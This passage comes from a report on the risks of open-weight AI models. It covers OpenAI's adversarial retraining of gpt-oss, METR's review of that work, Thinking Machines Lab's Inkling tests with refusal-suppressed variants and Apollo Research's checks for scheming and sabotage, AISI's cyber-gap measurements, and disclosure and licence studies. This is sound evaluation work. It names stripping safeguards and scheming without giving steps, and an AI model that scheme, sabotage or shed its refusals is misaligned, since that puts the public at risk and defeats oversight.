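OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues thought its release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do.

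The researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so their comparison probably overstated its lead over the other open-weight models, which could also have improved with retraining. But they may have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

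The baseline also rose during OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they were released partway through. These newer models were good enough at biology that gpt-oss looked like much less of an advance. SecureBio had finished its tests too early to include them. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models, because small increases can accumulate.

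### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI wanted recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests at the time. A mistake in ProtocolQA could therefore have changed whether a model was rated High.

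In response to the review, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, then reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors, and added a test of protocols that were not available online. The published paper also sets out the attacker's assumed resources and helps readers distinguish refusals from gaps in a model's knowledge.

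OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of METR's 17. It declined an urgent request to strengthen every evaluation by giving the model several attempts and counting the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. That expectation was plausible for cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues had found only minor improvements.

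METR had urgently recommended clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and it considered this recommendation only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The retrained gpt-oss beat the expert scores on three kinds of biology test and missed them on two. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how much better it would have had to do for OpenAI to reach a different conclusion, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

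METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not examine what might happen if someone with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker retrained the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own purposes, perhaps without intending any harm, and then publishes the new weights. A less capable attacker could start from that version.

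A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers but did not change its conclusions.

### Thinking Machines Lab's assessment of Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledged that neither Inkling nor the smaller Inkling-Small was at the frontier, so it mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether harmful capabilities could become easier to use because the models handle images and audio or are easy to adapt.

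The company ran three sets of internal tests. The first tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking and could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including by models acting as agents. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, using text, images and audio in 17 languages. In all three, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

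Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise an evaluation.

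Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find out how dangerous the models could become. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests on variants with suppressed refusals, used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling did not provide material help beyond what other open-weight models already offered. The main remaining weakness was that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play.

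The general benchmarks in the model card make this conclusion plausible. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2, which people could already download. It also scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, at 29.7% against 40.1%. A model that is weaker at general coding and reasoning is less likely to be exceptionally dangerous, though a model with a low average can still have one dangerous skill. The model card doesn't include the dangerous-capability scores that would settle the matter. It also lists no audio results for other open-weight models, so readers can't use it to judge how much Inkling added in audio, one of the areas that set it apart.

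By the time Thinking Machines Lab made its comparison, open-weight models had advanced a great deal since gpt-oss. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capability index in April 2026, compared with 147.3 for o3, the closed-weight model that OpenAI had used as a reference. A release in 2026 could therefore pass the test of adding little to existing open-weight models even if it was more capable than what had looked like the frontier a year earlier.

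### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed-weight models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks testing particular skills. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

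GLM-5.2 was further behind in AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stop because it cannot sustain a long plan, even if it has the necessary hacking skills.

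AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Other researchers have produced similar figures with different methods.

| What the researchers compared | Source | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
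| Combined index of cyber capability | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Length of hacking task a model can complete | Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | 5.7 months |
| General index of capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Length of general task a model can complete | Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |

Epoch AI's two general figures differ because they use different tests of whether an open-weight model has caught up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This gave an average gap of four months. When the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score, the gap was six months.

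Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open- and closed-weight models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Closed-weight developers also do not always release their strongest models, and the index cannot include unreleased models.

Using METR's measurements, Mozilla found that the length of task closed-weight models can complete with 50% reliability, measured in the hours a person would need, doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means the best closed-weight model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

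The gap between open-weight and closed models also varies by task, which averages don't show. Mozilla rates the best open-weight model as equal to or better than closed ones at coding websites, but much worse at professional knowledge work. These differences matter for risk too, and none of the figures in the table is specific to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

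AISI tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, and found a clear gap in cyber capability between it and the best closed-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when Moonshot AI already offered the model online but had not yet published its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed-weight models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

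On ExploitBench, the leading US models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about advanced hacking for Kimi K3 to learn. This explanation is speculative and rests on an allegation, but if it is right, filters on hosted models may also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models.

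### What a gap of a few months means

If a rule compares a new open-weight model with the best closed-weight models, the new model will usually count as adding no capability, because a closed-weight model could do the same things several months earlier. Under DeepSeek's tiers, for example, the strictest requirements would seldom apply to a model six months behind the frontier.

Such a comparison can also leave out the closed-weight models' safeguards. AISI and CAISI turned off the US models' system-level safeguards for their tests, but customers get the models with them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so an attacker could gain more from it than its lower scores suggest.

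Comparing the model only with other open-weight models avoids this mistake but still lets small increases add up. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If this continued and open-weight models stayed 5.7 months behind the closed-weight leaders, they would always complete tasks half as long, so the gap would look stable. But after two years, open-weight models could complete tasks more than 18 times as long as they can today. If developers released a record-setting open-weight model every two months, each would increase the length by only about 28% over the previous one.

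In July 2026, Kimi K3 raised the highest ExploitBench score for an open-weight model from 24.4% to 32.2%, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 raised it to 54.4% in August. That was more than double the score of Z.AI's own model from two months before, but still well below the scores of the leading closed-weight models.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how long withholding weights would delay attackers, though the delay depends on the model. People could already download close equivalents of gpt-oss and Inkling, so withholding those two models would have delayed attackers very little. Withholding a model that would be the best open-weight one delays them only until another developer releases an equal. Kimi K3, for example, lost its lead on ExploitBench about a month after its release.

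Frontier developers can gain more. AISI describes the gap between the best closed-weight models and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the closed models to repair systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Based on past experience, defenders might have four to seven months. AISI cautions that this range does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score suggested that open-weight models had not yet matched those jumps four months after Mythos Preview.

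Attacks may become cheaper as the abilities spread. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable in these attacks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Defenders benefit from the same lower prices, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on whether defenders have used the preparation time.

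### Missing evidence

All these studies measure what models can do in tests rather than the harm they cause. AISI's test networks have no active defenders and don't penalize an attacker for setting off an alarm. The biology tests mostly use harmless questions as stand-ins for parts of a dangerous project. Their scores may overstate how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory, or understate it if the model can help with something nobody tested.

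The evidence of harm is strongest for image generators, but gpt-oss and Inkling produce only text, so their assessments do not measure that harm. To show that open weights contributed to a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, researchers would need to trace the incident to a downloaded model and then show that the attacker could not have done the same with a hosted model or without AI. That is hard when nobody monitors the copies, so researchers cannot determine whether open weights have done serious harm from a lack of known cases or from a high test score.

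Developers also lack a shared baseline. OpenAI named three open-weight models and tested them without retraining. Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with models from a much later and stronger generation. Both could report a small added risk even though they measured it against very different baselines. A public body such as AISI or CAISI could keep a fixed set of reference models, put each through the same worst-case training and publish how new releases compare. The method still needs work, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists worst-case and marginal risk among its open research questions, including how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time or data.

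Outsiders have repeated some of the ordinary tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. AISI reached a similar judgment. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 had no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest set of challenges. This agreement makes the ranking fairly reliable.

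Worst-case results are harder to check. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, and says it probably slightly underestimated them as a result. Wallace and colleagues described their retraining only in outline and kept the retrained weights private to avoid helping attackers. That was sensible, but it means other researchers cannot simply rerun the study. OpenAI could give a government institute the retrained model and the unpublished thresholds in confidence, and the institute could report whether it reached the same conclusion.

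## Do open developers disclose more?

Arguments for lighter duties on open models and for heavier duties on closed ones both rest on the assumption that developers who publish their weights also tell the public more. The EU relies on this assumption when it exempts open models from some documentation requirements. The best available test is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. Open-weight developers score higher on average, but two companies account for most of the difference, and the open-weight group has no clear lead on safety disclosure.

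### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind each company's flagship model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. For example, a company earns one point for naming the five largest public datasets used in training, and another for testing for risks before release and publishing the results at release. Disclosing a bad result earns the same point as disclosing a good one, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

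Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but that comparison is shaky because Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

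The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven of the 13 scored companies wrote their own reports and averaged 54 points. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, and those companies averaged 25. Companies that write their own reports often reveal information they had never published, so part of the overall fall in scores may be because fewer companies wrote their own.

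Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

The 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. It covers models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so it predates California's disclosure law and the EU's power to fine companies for not publishing a summary of their training content.

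### Scores by openness

The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight closed-weight developers. Among the open-weight developers, IBM scored 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Among the closed-weight developers, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, followed by Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), and Midjourney and xAI (14 each).

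The median, by contrast, is lower for the open-weight developers (32) than for the others (37). Without IBM, the open-weight average would drop to 39.

The next table breaks the scores down by topic. The percentages are averages calculated from the companies' published scores.

| Topic (number of indicators) | Five open-weight developers | Eight closed-weight developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta only |
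|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: sources and properties (17) | 46% | 14% | 22% |
| Computing power and energy (9) | 40% | 17% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 80% | 13% | 75% |
| Abilities (4) | 60% | 28% | 50% |
| Risks (5) | 40% | 28% | 13% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 32% | 40% | 7% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 40% | 45% | 10% |

The open-weight developers have their largest lead on basic facts about the model. Much of that lead comes from publishing the weights, because the downloaded files show a model's size and architecture. These developers also lead on training data, mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs.

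The closed-weight developers did slightly better on safeguards and monitoring. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are among the most widely used open ones, earned one of a possible 15 points for disclosures about safeguards. The monitoring indicators mostly cover things any developer can publish, such as a procedure for reporting flaws or a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and IBM earned all seven. It would be fair, though, to excuse open developers from counting misuse of copies they cannot see.

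Wan and colleagues report that the open-weight group led in all three parts of the index, including the part on what happens after release. On 33 of the 36 indicators in that part, however, the open-weight developers averaged 15.8 points and the other developers averaged 16.4, so any lead must come from the remaining three, which cover accountability.

### Business customers and company choice

A company's score is more closely related to who its customers are than to how it releases its models. The four companies that sell their models mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it asks more questions than a consumer would.

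Without the four business suppliers, the open-weight developers average 30 and the closed-weight ones 28, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 2. These groups of three and six companies are too small to prove that openness has no effect. Among the business suppliers, the two with open weights still scored higher, averaging 81 against 56 for the other two, but IBM's exceptional score accounts for much of that difference.

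Changes over time are no more conclusive. Mistral's flagship was an open-weight model in the 2024 index and an API-only model in 2025. Its score fell from 55 to 18, and it lost all its points for data, computing power and other resources. But Mistral also stopped writing its own report, so the drop may not be due to the change in openness. Meta kept publishing weights and writing reports, and its score still fell from 60 to 31.

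Companies' own choices explain more of the difference in disclosure than openness does. IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and no law or market pressure at the time forced either result. Writer, which did not publish its weights, came second overall with a score of 72. A regulator that accepted open weights in place of documentation would have excused Alibaba, which scored 26, but not Writer.

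### Matched models, opposite gaps

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 are both reasoning models from the first half of 2025, though o3 was stronger. Their developers' total scores were almost equal, but their disclosures hardly overlapped.

On training data, computing power and basic facts about the model, DeepSeek earned 10 of 30 points and OpenAI earned one. DeepSeek disclosed the size of its training data and the hardware and time it used for training. On risks, safeguards and monitoring, OpenAI earned 12 of 17 points and DeepSeek earned two. OpenAI published its pre-release risk results, named its outside evaluators and reported how well its safeguards worked. DeepSeek therefore disclosed more than OpenAI about matters relevant to copyright but less about misuse, even though anyone could download its R1 model and nobody could download OpenAI's o3.

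Two model cards from 2026 show a similar contrast. Z.AI's card for GLM-5.3 explains where the model's gains came from but omits safety results. Anthropic's card for the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports safety failures in detail but names no training datasets.

Open-weight developers can disclose more than Z.AI did. Thinking Machines Lab published less evidence about Inkling than Anthropic did about its models, but its evidence covered the same kinds of questions.

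### The missing data recipe

Open-weight developers most often fall short on training data, where openness ought to help most. None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla reviewed in August 2026 came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. It is hard to tell how close any of them came, because the ten conditions Mozilla prints beside this finding are from the Initiative's older definition of open-source software, which does not cover training data.

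Some developers do publish such a recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the Swiss public model Apertus, identifies the exact version of every training dataset, and all of the datasets are public. The developers also released their training and evaluation code, a list of known limitations and the summary of training content that EU law requires. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares models component by component, rates OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as far more open than Meta's Llama. The most open developers tend to be public or research bodies, which have less reason to keep a recipe secret from competitors.

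Most models on Hugging Face come with very little documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tried to generate a standard inventory of parts from model pages and found, on average, only 19.5% of the model-card information it looked for. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of models declare their training datasets in the site's metadata.

These averages include many hobby projects, so they are a poor guide to large developers. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from the site. Better documentation for those 200 would help far more people than a small improvement across two million models.

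### Restrictions that disappear in copies

Documentation also has to reach the people who use modified versions. When someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model and uploads the result, they decide what to write on its new page. The model's abilities carry over in the weights, but its licence terms and warnings carry over only if the modifier repeats them.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often that happens. They used an October 2025 snapshot of 2.1 million models on Hugging Face to reconstruct more than a million links between a model and the one it came from. They then followed the 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, for up to ten steps. A program searched each licence for such restrictions. It found 91% of the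 restrictive licences among 200 that the researchers had also checked by hand.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps from the original, which gives roughly 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

A missing restriction would matter less if readers could still work out which terms applied, so Xu and colleagues also counted the descendants whose public records allowed any judgment. A model failed if it had no recognisable licence, or if its ancestors' records were missing or in unresolved conflict. Only 38% passed after one step and 9% after seven.

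Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models fail from that point on. The figure for one step is more worrying, because most direct copies already lack the necessary records and these are the modified models businesses are most likely to use.

Openness alone may not be the cause. Xu and colleagues made a similar measurement on PyPI, a public library of Python software, starting from packages whose strict licence requires derived works to stay open. On a scale from 0 to 1, licence strictness in the software that depended on those packages fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas developers need not name the parent of a fine-tuned model. The two measurements differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

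Hugging Face could require every uploader to declare a licence. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, enforcing this rule on three-quarters of the models with no clear licence moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20, though individual runs ranged from eight to more than 30. A rule that only passed a parent model's terms to its descendants had no effect at enforcement rates below half, partly because many families of models have no clear terms to pass down. The simulated declaration rule treats models with unknown terms as restricted, which is bound to make more models appear settled.

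The study covers one website at one time. It measures public evidence of restrictions rather than their legal force, and a restriction can still bind someone who has never seen it. Criminals will ignore a restriction whether or not it is posted, so losing it mainly hurts honest companies that want to know what they may do. Warnings about a model's faults probably disappear in the same way, but Xu and colleagues did not measure those.

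Many developers impose no restrictions on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the top 500 open-weight models and found that 61% had permissive licences, while about 21% had terms that restricted use. It also argues that the popular Apache 2.0 licence grants rights too broad to allow restrictions on later users. Apertus 1.5 uses that licence but requires users to accept a use policy before downloading the model. On this reading of the licence, someone who gets a copy from an earlier downloader may never have agreed to the policy.

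### What the weights reveal and what they leave out

Whether a developer needs to write something down depends on whether outsiders could find it out for themselves.

| Fact | Can outsiders learn it from published weights? | What the developer has to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Yes | The same facts, if it keeps the weights |
| Abilities, and how easily safeguards come off | Yes, by paying for their own tests | Its own results, with the code and prompts |
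| Sources and filtering of training data | No | The main sources, and what it removed and how |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | No | How much it found, or that it did not check |
| Computing power and energy used in training | No | The amounts, or who holds the figures |
| Tests before release and reasons for releasing | No | What it tested, what outsiders found and why it went ahead |
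| Intended uses, restrictions and known faults | No, except for faults they find themselves | A notice that modifiers can copy and computers can read |
| How people use the model | No | Usage figures, if it hosts the model; otherwise, that it cannot count copies |
| Later changes | A downloaded copy does not change | A dated record of every version and change |

Developers have to write down most of these facts however open the model is. If the model is closed, they may give some of the facts to an outside assessor instead of the public.

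As the row on overlap shows, none of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Open weights do not solve this, since nobody can check for overlap without the training data. They do let outsiders repeat a developer's tests, but only if the developer publishes its code and prompts. AI21 Labs and IBM did so for tests of ability, and only IBM did so for tests of risk.

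The last row is the only one where hosted models need more paperwork than downloadable ones. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the documents that govern several hosted models and found that none required the provider to tell an auditor when a model changed. In both cases it could check, providers had not kept to their own notice periods. One model's pattern of bias changed within a year while its name stayed the same. A developer of API-only models should therefore date each test result, name the exact version tested and keep that version available long enough for someone else to repeat the test.
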